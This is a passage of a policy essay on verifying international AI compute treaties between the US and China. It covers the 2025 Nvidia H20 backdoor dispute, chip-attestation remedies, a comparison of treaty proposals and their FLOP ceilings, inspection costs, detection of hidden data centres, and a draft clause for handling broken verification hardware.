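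The two fears are hard to settle together because they concern the same component. Attestation only works if the owner can't read the secret key, so the owner can't be allowed to inspect the part of the device that holds it. But then the owner can't be sure what else that part contains. Letting the owner inspect it would reassure the owner, but the verifier would worry that the owner had read the key.

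### The dispute over the H20

The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States restricted exports of better ones. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged "backdoor" risks. According to the English version of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips, and claimed US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature.

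The suspicion had some basis in US policy. A week earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended using location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". China's Ministry of State Security had just warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and suggested using domestic chips for sensitive posts.

A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, but it can lead to a formal security review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

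Nvidia denied the claim the same evening. The next day a People's Daily opinion piece urged the company to prove that its chips were safe, as Jiang (2025) reported in *'How can we trust you?'*. By 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

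Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against hardwired controls by citing the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while keeping a way for the government to read them. Researchers found flaws in the chip that could have let others tamper with it. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, but calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". This distinction doesn't help a treaty much, because a verification device that its owner could turn off would be useless.

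The regulator doesn't appear to have published any evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Beijing also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The dispute is therefore ambiguous evidence of how China would respond to a treaty device. Still, a proposal in Congress was enough to raise suspicion about chips already on sale, and the manufacturer's denial didn't end it.

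### What China has and hasn't rejected

Other Chinese comments followed the regulator's line. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee at the industry ministry, said the summons was consistent with international practice, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025). But all these objections concerned chips that only the United States could track, and none addressed an arrangement in which China could check American chips on the same terms.

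There is also some Chinese support for cooperation. Petrie and colleagues quote a statement issued in Beijing in March 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The scientists compared the need for coordination on AI with the cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. In November 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

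These statements endorse a goal but no particular device. No senior Chinese official appears to have publicly accepted or rejected reciprocal verification through chips. The H20 dispute alone is not enough evidence to predict a refusal, but China would very probably refuse a system that an American company operated or that could shut down Chinese chips from abroad.

### Testing the remedies

An open design would let both sides search for hidden functions. Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers recommend building its security processor from OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are open-source root-of-trust designs. Showing that the finished device matches the published design is harder. Petrie and colleagues want every party to be satisfied with how the supply chain is monitored, which could mean allowing Chinese engineers inside an American or Taiwanese factory. That access may be harder to negotiate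 than the device itself.

Joint development goes further, because each side would have engineers who knew why every part was there. This would make it harder, though still possible, to insert a weakness unnoticed. The engineers would also learn a great deal about how to attack the device, so the design would have to be secure against people who had helped create it.

Random destructive inspection can reassure an owner as well as a verifier. Suppose country B supplies 1,100 monitors to country A, which picks 100 at random, takes them apart and installs the rest. A would have a better than 99% chance of opening at least one compromised monitor if B had hidden an off-switch in 55 of them, but only a 9% chance if B had hidden a spying circuit in a single one. Sampling therefore protects A much better against a mass shutdown than against espionage.

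Each side could instead make the monitors it uses to check the other. The verifier would no longer have to worry about the other side's chips, but the owner would have a foreign device in its data centre. A monitor attached to a passive optical splitter would receive a copy of the traffic but couldn't send commands to the chips, so it couldn't shut them down. The owner would mainly have to control what the monitor sent out of the building.

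Sharing control among several governments is difficult. Under Petrie and colleagues' proposal, a quorum of states could set the chips' rules. If a change needed signatures from three of five governments, and the five included China, the United States and two close US allies, the United States and its allies could overrule China. China would probably demand a veto, and so would the United States. But if both rivals also had to sign the regular firmware updates that FlexHEG chips may need to keep running, either could shut down every chip in both countries by refusing.

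The chips should therefore keep running under the last agreed rules when governments disagree. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" as one kind of baseline rule, which would at least protect ordinary uses. However, keeping the old rules could leave a security flaw unrepaired while the governments argued.

The last remedy is a report that reveals only whether the owner complied. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse expect that some states won't accept chips that "call home" with details of their work. They propose that each chip check compliance locally and block forbidden computations. This reduces the risk of spying but increases the fear of an off-switch, since a chip that can block its owner's work is close to what the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of selling. A chip that only reported violations would probably be easier to accept.

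Even a yes-or-no report can leak secrets if the verifier chooses the questions. Suppose B may ask whether a training run used fewer than *X* operations, and may keep changing *X*. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so ten answers would narrow it to

1/2^10 = 1/1,024

of its original size. The treaty would have to fix the questions in advance. The reports should also be unencrypted, so that the owner can read them, and should use a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, which leaves no room for hidden data. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle prove compliance while revealing nothing else, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say they are still too expensive for most AI work.

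Some of these remedies have precedents, mostly from nuclear arms control.

| Remedy | Closest precedent | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Open designs | From 2010, British staff examined the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment at a centre in England | Partly. By 2019 their overseers could give only limited assurance, in part because staff struggled to match the code to the products |
| Joint development | American and Russian laboratories worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on radiation detectors for surplus weapons material, from 1996 to 2002 | They demonstrated prototypes, but inspectors never used them on real declared weapons material |
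| Destructive inspection of samples | IAEA laboratories use up small samples of nuclear material in testing | In routine use, but the samples are much simpler than chips |
| Monitors made by each side | Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors each watched a missile plant in the other's country. The Americans had their own X-ray scanner | It ran until 2001 |
| Shared control | At least three of seven keyholders from several countries must help unlock the master key for the internet's naming system | In use since 2010, but the keyholders don't represent governments |
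| Compliance-only reports | The same radiation detectors were designed to show inspectors only a red or green light | Demonstrated only |

Destructive sampling and each side's own monitors have the best records because both have worked in real treaties. Neither precedent involved a device attached to equipment that its owner was using for valuable secret work, so chips would be a harder case. A treaty that combined both methods with fixed, readable reports would still avoid most of what China objected to in 2025. It would give up automatic enforcement, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

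### What Huawei's chips leave uncovered

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wrote in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He gave no source, and he opposes the chip bills in Congress partly because he thinks they help Huawei, so the figure is only a rough guide. If it is right, Huawei shipped more than five times as many chips in six months as Nvidia's location tool covers.

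A Huawei chip may be less powerful than an H100. If each were half as powerful, the 572,000 chips would equal 286,000 H100s. That is only about 1.4% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing power, but it would be enough for nearly three clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

China also relies on American chips less than Washington permits. President Trump allowed sales of the H200, which *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) estimates is about six times as powerful as the H20. But in November 2026 Nvidia was selling only small amounts to China because Beijing had been slow to approve purchases, according to *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026).

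If only American chips carried the mechanism, China could check the chips in American data centres, but the United States could check few of the chips in Chinese ones. The United States would then have good reason to reject the mechanism for a treaty with China. It could still serve an agreement between the United States and countries that buy nearly all their chips from American companies. For a treaty with China, Huawei would have to build a compatible mechanism into its chips, or inspectors would have to attach monitors to them.

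### The official talks

In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two countries would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He said they also expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes his remarks, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the same topics.

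Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of the mechanisms discussed so far could verify this, because a chip's location and operation count don't show whether an officer approved a decision.

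As of early December 2026, no official on either side appears to have said publicly that verification technology has been discussed in the dialogue or any other government channel. This is only weak evidence against a later agreement, since an incident hotline doesn't need verification and new talks often begin with easier subjects. Trump's position is a more serious obstacle, because governments that don't want limits have little reason to discuss how to verify them. On the day he met Xi, he said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

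Chip policy could also make agreement harder. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An agreement there to set up a technical group on verification would be a much better sign than another statement about human control.

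### From a shared specification to a pilot

The first milestone is a technical specification that engineers from both countries write together and publish in English and Chinese. It should state what the device may measure, what it may send out, who holds each key, and what happens when the governments disagree. A good test is whether separate teams in each country can use it to build devices that accept each other's reports. Academics could do this without official support, so success would be modest evidence that governments would agree. The lack of such a specification by the end of 2028 would be a bad sign, because writing one takes little work compared with everything that comes after it.

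A joint test should follow, perhaps in a third country and on older chips. Each side would bring its own monitors and try to deceive the other side's monitors and find hidden functions in them. The two teams should publish one set of results, including any disagreements. The test would provide much stronger evidence if government laboratories took part than if it were between universities.

Participation by a Chinese chipmaker such as Huawei would probably change a forecast of treaty feasibility the most. Huawei would have to supply current chips and enough documentation for foreign engineers to connect a monitor or check an attestation. It is unlikely to do that without Beijing's approval, so its participation would be evidence about the government's position as well as the technology.

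The last milestone is a pilot at one working data centre in each country. The nuclear precedent is encouraging. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured the force of a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, and two years later a treaty limiting the size of such tests, signed in 1974, took effect. An AI pilot might cover 1,000 chips at each site for six months. During the pilot, the host should disconnect the foreign monitors without warning. The chips should keep working, and the other side should notice that the reports have stopped.

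## What treaties would lose if the hardware were late, broken or refused

If a rival's chips stopped sending credible reports, some treaties could carry on with more inspectors, while others would have little left to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and for ways to verify them. It divides the work into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. For each job, it records which policies each proposal includes, but not how much the proposal depends on them, so sorting the eight by their need for hardware takes some judgement.

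### Which designs need the hardware

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would make training above 10^25 operations technically infeasible as well as illegal. Chips would stop at a tamper-proof cap on operations, need licences to keep running, and connect only in fixed groups. They compare hardware controls, chip tracking and law to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if any one is missing. They also concede that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

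The tripod comparison probably overstates the damage. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the same proposal includes on-site inspectors, cameras and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Without working caps, the treaty could no longer promise to prevent a forbidden run, but inspectors might still catch one.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* is more exposed because, in the comparison, it has remote off-switches, cryptographic proof of training and limits on the links between chips, but no inspectors or cameras. Of the eight proposals, only this one and the Pause Button have no policy for finding hidden sites. The proposals that rely most on the hardware would therefore have the fewest other safeguards if chips escaped it.

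*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. The treaty would allow on-chip mechanisms, but it would give inspectors continuing physical access at first because owners could probably get around current chip security. Better hardware would later mean fewer inspections and more freedom to use the chips.

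Three of the other proposals focus on verification methods and set no limit on training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification, only one of which is inside the AI chip. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues also combines chip mechanisms with inspectors, cameras and outside intelligence, as does Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Of the last two proposals, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, relies mostly on licensing, with off-switches as a backup, and *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, uses no chip mechanisms.

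| Design | Ceiling on a training run | Role of chip mechanisms | What would be left without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Needed | Licences, registers and companies' own reports |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Needed for prevention | Inspectors and cameras that could catch a violation |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Make it cheaper | All the main rules, with more staff and more idle chips |
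| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Make it faster to enforce | Licences, inspectors and satellite surveillance |
| Baker and colleagues | None set | Make it cheaper | The layers that rely on people |
| Harack and colleagues | None set | Make it cheaper | Inspectors, cameras and outside intelligence |
| Scher and Thiergart | None set | Make it cheaper | Inspectors, cameras, reruns and outside intelligence |
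| Wasil and colleagues | None set | Not used | Everything |

The ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000, and a state needs far fewer chips to exceed a low one. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10^24 operations, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. Scaling up their figures gives the times for the other two ceilings.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
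|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |

### Evidence that needs no new chips

The draft treaty would first require every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared site within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could mostly stay where they are, while the owners of small clusters would move them to a shared site and use them remotely. Each state would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so a state couldn't report working chips as scrap and keep them.

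The 120-day deadline looks too short. An appendix to the same draft expects authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth. It expects the rest to take two years. Most chips are in the big clusters, so the delay affects a small share of computing power. It is still a problem for a treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because 100 chips could reach that in four months.

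Gathering the chips also makes resident inspectors affordable. The draft doesn't say how many inspectors it would need, but keeping two foreign inspectors on duty at all hours would take roughly ten people per site, or $3 million a year at $300,000 each. If chips cost $30,000 each, that yearly cost is 10% of the price of the chips at a site with 1,000 chips, 1% at a site with 10,000 and 0.1% at a site with 100,000. Monitoring 500 sites with 10,000 chips each would take about 5,000 inspectors and cost $1.5 billion a year, compared with $150 billion for the chips.

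Cameras can cover a data centre's aisles and doors while inspectors are away. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. In a data centre, cameras and seals can show that chips stayed in their racks and that nobody rewired them, but not what the chips computed.

Inspectors can check declared work by rerunning some of it. The owner keeps the code, the data and saved copies of the model for each job, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen stretches and see whether the results match. Repeating 1% of the work takes about 1% more computing. Under the draft, inspectors would review code and data at the site and couldn't take storage devices away, which protects the owner. But the verifier also needs to trust the computer that does the rerun, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data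 centre that both sides trust would be very hard to build.

Until the verification hardware exists, both sides could assemble a small machine inside the declared site, using parts each had chosen at random, and rerun declared work on it. Reruns would confirm only the work the owner declared. Slow links between small groups of chips would make it harder to use undeclared computing time for training.

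The last substitute is to switch the chips off. The draft requires this wherever other methods can't provide enough assurance, and it requires continuous checks, by inspectors or another approved method, that the chips stay off. A chip without power can't compute, whatever its firmware reports. Inspectors can seal the breakers and put their own meter on the power supply. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW when running, so secretly running a tenth of the chips would add about 1 MW to a reading that should be close to zero.

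Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that known chips can be controlled because, in the worst case, someone can cut the power to a whole site from one point. That is reasonable as engineering, but it assumes that a government would accept losing the site. The power is also easy to restore. If a state expelled the inspectors and switched 10,000 chips back on, it could pass 10^24 operations in 28 hours. Storing the network cables elsewhere under joint seal would add some delay.

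### Late hardware

Waiting for hardware-enabled verification could delay a treaty for years. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that would hold up against a state that fears being caught. They think retrofitting would take another one to two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips, for a total of three to seven years. As of November 2025, they weren't aware of significant progress.

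The draft treaty by staff at MIRI would start without the hardware. MIRI says inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology. If the hardware were late, all of the draft's main rules would still apply, including the ceiling on training, the register and the ban on large undeclared clusters. Designs that depend on automatic caps or off-switches would have to use substitutes such as inspections or wait for the hardware.

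Seven years of resident inspectors at 500 sites would cost about $10.5 billion. Idle chips could easily cost more. A $30,000 chip that lasts four years loses $7,500 of its value each year, whether or not anyone uses it. A site with 10,000 chips therefore loses $75 million each year it is switched off, while the inspectors who could let it run would cost $3 million a year. If inspectors could cover only half of the 500 sites in the first year, the other half would be switched off and lose almost $19 billion. Training inspectors before a treaty takes effect is therefore probably the cheapest way to prepare for late hardware.

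The intrusion is harder to measure. Foreign staff would work inside the data centres for years, and the draft would let them see the code and training data for every run above 10^22 operations. Chips that reported a few agreed facts would reveal much less.

### Refusal

The obvious objection to starting now is that states may not let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist and that verification could leak sensitive information. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors, cameras and shutdown would be enough, but they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, so their analysis doesn't show whether governments would accept these measures.

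Some of the precedents are weaker than they look. The draft points out that the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and others at meat plants whenever animals are slaughtered, but in both cases a government is inspecting companies under its own laws. Under the 1987 missile treaty, each side's inspectors could check large vehicles leaving the other's factories but couldn't enter the buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency does send people inside, and it monitors more than 700 facilities, though mostly in countries without nuclear weapons. Under an AI treaty, two nuclear powers would have to admit each other's staff to buildings that hold some of their most valuable secrets.

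The effect of a refusal depends on what the state refuses. If it rejects foreign devices but admits inspectors, the treaty can keep every rule in the draft at the staffing cost given above. This case is plausible because China's objections in 2025 were to devices that only the United States could control.

A state that accepts devices but refuses human inspectors is harder to deal with. The draft allows for this at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, by giving them more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. That makes sense if the automated checks are good, but if the hardware is late or broken, a rival will have the weakest evidence about the sites that worry it most.

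One answer is to let each state keep a few uninspected chips. Under a ceiling of 10^27 operations, exempting 1,000 H100-equivalents would be fairly safe, because those chips would take 32 years to reach the ceiling. Under a ceiling of 10^24 they would take 12 days, so the treaty would have to keep large groups of AI chips out of uninspected sites. This is a disadvantage of a low ceiling, since it forces a dispute over military access that a looser treaty could avoid.

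If a state refuses both inspectors and monitoring devices, other states can verify little. They can use satellites without permission, but flying aircraft overhead requires access to airspace, and getting electricity records requires help from utilities. A rival could check compliance with a ban on building large new data centres, but not what existing ones were doing. A treaty limited to such a ban would involve almost no intrusion, need few staff and leave no chips idle, but it could limit only the largest clusters.

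A state can also sign the treaty and then refuse a particular visit. Under the draft, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection, and each state faces at most 20 such inspections a year. In a day, a state could stop a forbidden job and delete files, but it probably couldn't remove thousands of chips, especially as officials may search vehicles leaving the site. The bigger problem is that the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. At first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. With two members, it would be simpler to give each state a fixed number of inspections that the other can't veto.

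### Slow breaks and class breaks

If a laboratory could forge a chip's reports but needed two days of work on each chip, a state could defeat a low ceiling on training runs, while a very high ceiling would stay mostly intact. To exceed 10^24 operations in about four months, the state would have to forge reports from 100 chips, which would take one laboratory less than seven months. To exceed 10^27 in the same time, it would have to forge reports from 100,000 chips, which would take one laboratory about 550 years.

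Physical inspection can replace the lost evidence, but its cost again varies widely, depending on how many chips are broken. In a state with a million chips, inspectors would need to examine only 29 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one broken chip if 100,000 were broken, but about 30,000 if only 100 were. If each examination destroyed a $30,000 chip, the first search would cost less than $1 million and the second about $900 million. For a low ceiling, sealing every rack and keeping people on site would be better, even after the chips have started reporting automatically.

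Chips could keep running while inspectors did this, unless the inspectors found signs of tampering. The work would also be only modestly intrusive, because inspectors would examine hardware rather than anyone's models or data.

After a class break, no reports of location, operations or firmware from chips of that design could count as evidence. Inspectors could still count chips, check seals and rerun declared work. Rules about where chips may be and limits on how many chips share fast links could still be verified. Limits on total operations would be harder to verify. Inspectors could calculate an upper bound from the number of chips, the hours and the peak speed, but it would be too high to rule out a violation at any large site.

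Without working verification hardware, the owner would have to accept resident inspectors and reruns, split the chips into small groups with slow links, or switch them off. Switching off 100,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $185 million in lost value, not counting the services they would have provided. Treaty parties that had dismissed their inspectors because the chips worked so well would be in the worst position, since they would need hundreds of trained people within days.

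A flaw in one chip design might not affect chips of a different design, which is a good reason to use monitors from more than one maker, even if that costs more. Monitors that share a signing service or a basic circuit could still fail together, so designers should check what the products have in common.

### Chips outside the system

The treaty could also fail even if all the hardware works, because a state could train a forbidden model on chips it never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if nobody can find hidden sites, the system monitors only the computing power that states choose to declare.

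Large data centres are easy to spot by their cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres but must remove 10 MW of heat, so it usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which are unusual on such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

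Smaller data centres are also harder to identify by their electricity use. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for a determined agency to check each one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, roughly what 100 H100-equivalents need. Millions of other commercial customers use about that much, so an inspector would learn very little from a meter reading.

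The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open analysis, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is decent evidence that outsiders can find sites of 10 MW, but only weak evidence that nobody can find smaller ones, because four is a small sample and intelligence agencies have better images and can also use informants and intercepted messages. Scher and colleagues likewise think that clusters of 10,000 can probably be found, that it is unclear whether clusters of 1,000 can, and that finding anything below 100 may be quite difficult, but this is their judgement and not a second measurement.

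All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A state could put chips inside an aluminium smelter, which already has heavy power lines. The draft treaty would therefore require inspections of all smelters, desalination plants and other large users of electricity. That is feasible because there aren't many of them, but it means letting foreign inspectors into industries that have nothing to do with AI.

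Sales records also help limit how much computing power could go untraced. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million units of AI computing power to the companies that own them, but it had located data centres holding only 15% of the total. It focused on large, visible sites, so a fuller search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million units, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Some of these probably belong to small, honest owners, but a tenth of them would be enough for a cluster of 100,000.

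The remaining evidence would come mostly from people. Builders, electricians and engineers know where large sites are, so the draft treaty offers whistleblowers protection and asylum, but a small site employs fewer people who might report it. Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop the stock of hidden chips from growing, and old chips eventually fail. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms each year cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, the hidden chips could do more each year even if 5% of them failed annually, so the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

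The lowest ceiling a treaty can enforce therefore depends in practice on the smallest site that can be found. A site just too small to find, with slightly under 10,000 H100-equivalents, could pass 10^24 operations in a little over a day but would need more than three years to reach 10^27. A ceiling of 10^27 is therefore much easier to enforce at first. But if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, developers could match the capability of today's 10^27 model with only 10^24 operations after about six years, and a fixed ceiling of 10^27 would by then allow far more capable models.

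Scher and colleagues chose the low ceiling partly as a buffer. They expect models trained with 10^24 operations to be safe given current algorithms, so one hidden breach shouldn't be a disaster. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were too hard to detect. An AI treaty could similarly begin by covering only the training runs that governments can detect with the available evidence, provided it has a way to tighten the rules later.

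### A clause that plans for failure

The draft treaty's voting rules could stop its sensible power-off rule from working. A technical body decides whether the evidence at a site is good enough, but any member of the Executive Council can veto its decisions. If someone broke the security of Chinese chips, China could apparently veto the finding that they had to be switched off, and the United States could do the same for its own chips. The head of the technical body can make some urgent changes for 30 days without approval, but these don't include changes to verification methods.

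A better clause would settle the consequences before anyone knew whose chips would be affected. One version might read:

1. Neither party shall rely on chip reports alone. At every declared site, each party shall also collect evidence from its own monitors, from reruns of declared work or from inspectors.
2. If anyone publishes an attack that forges chip reports, either party may demand a test. Within 14 days, engineers from both parties shall try the attack on ten chips drawn at random from a sealed stock. If it succeeds in less than one working day per chip, reports from that design stop counting as evidence. If it succeeds more slowly, each party may inspect ten times as many chips as before. Neither party may veto the result.
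3. Within 72 hours of a demand, the owner shall admit inspectors from a list that both parties have already approved. Thirty days after a successful fast attack, the owner shall switch off any affected chips that inspectors cannot cover.
4. The owner shall repair or replace the broken parts in front of inspectors, finishing half within 12 months and the rest within 24. After that, unrepaired chips shall stay off until inspectors witness their repair or destruction.
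5. At first, no more than 128 chips may share fast links, and inspectors shall remain at every site. The parties may relax these limits for a chip design only after it passes a year-long attack trial and its reports agree with the inspectors' findings for a further year. A later successful fast attack restores the original limits.

The numbers are guesses that negotiators could change, but each paragraph deals with a particular failure. The first matters most when a state has found an attack and kept it secret, because provisions triggered by a published break would not apply. If chip reports and a separate monitor each missed 30% of violations independently, together they would miss 9%. But if both depended on the same signing key, one theft could defeat both, so the parties should treat them as a single source.

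Suppose a state has a million declared chips at 50 sites, and researchers publish an attack that affects the 400,000 chips at 20 of the sites. The rival state demands a test the same day. Inspectors arrive within three days, and two weeks later engineers confirm that the attack takes an hour per chip. Monitoring all 20 sites continuously takes 200 inspectors. If only 150 are ready after another 30 days, the five sites without inspectors have to switch off their 100,000 chips. The other 600,000 chips have a different design and keep reporting.

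A state that secretly knew how to break its rival's chips could misuse a clause like this by publishing the attack just when the rival most needed the chips. That is why inspectors come first and the power stays on for another month. Each state would also have a strong reason to keep enough of the other's inspectors trained and approved, because every missing inspector would leave some of its own chips idle.
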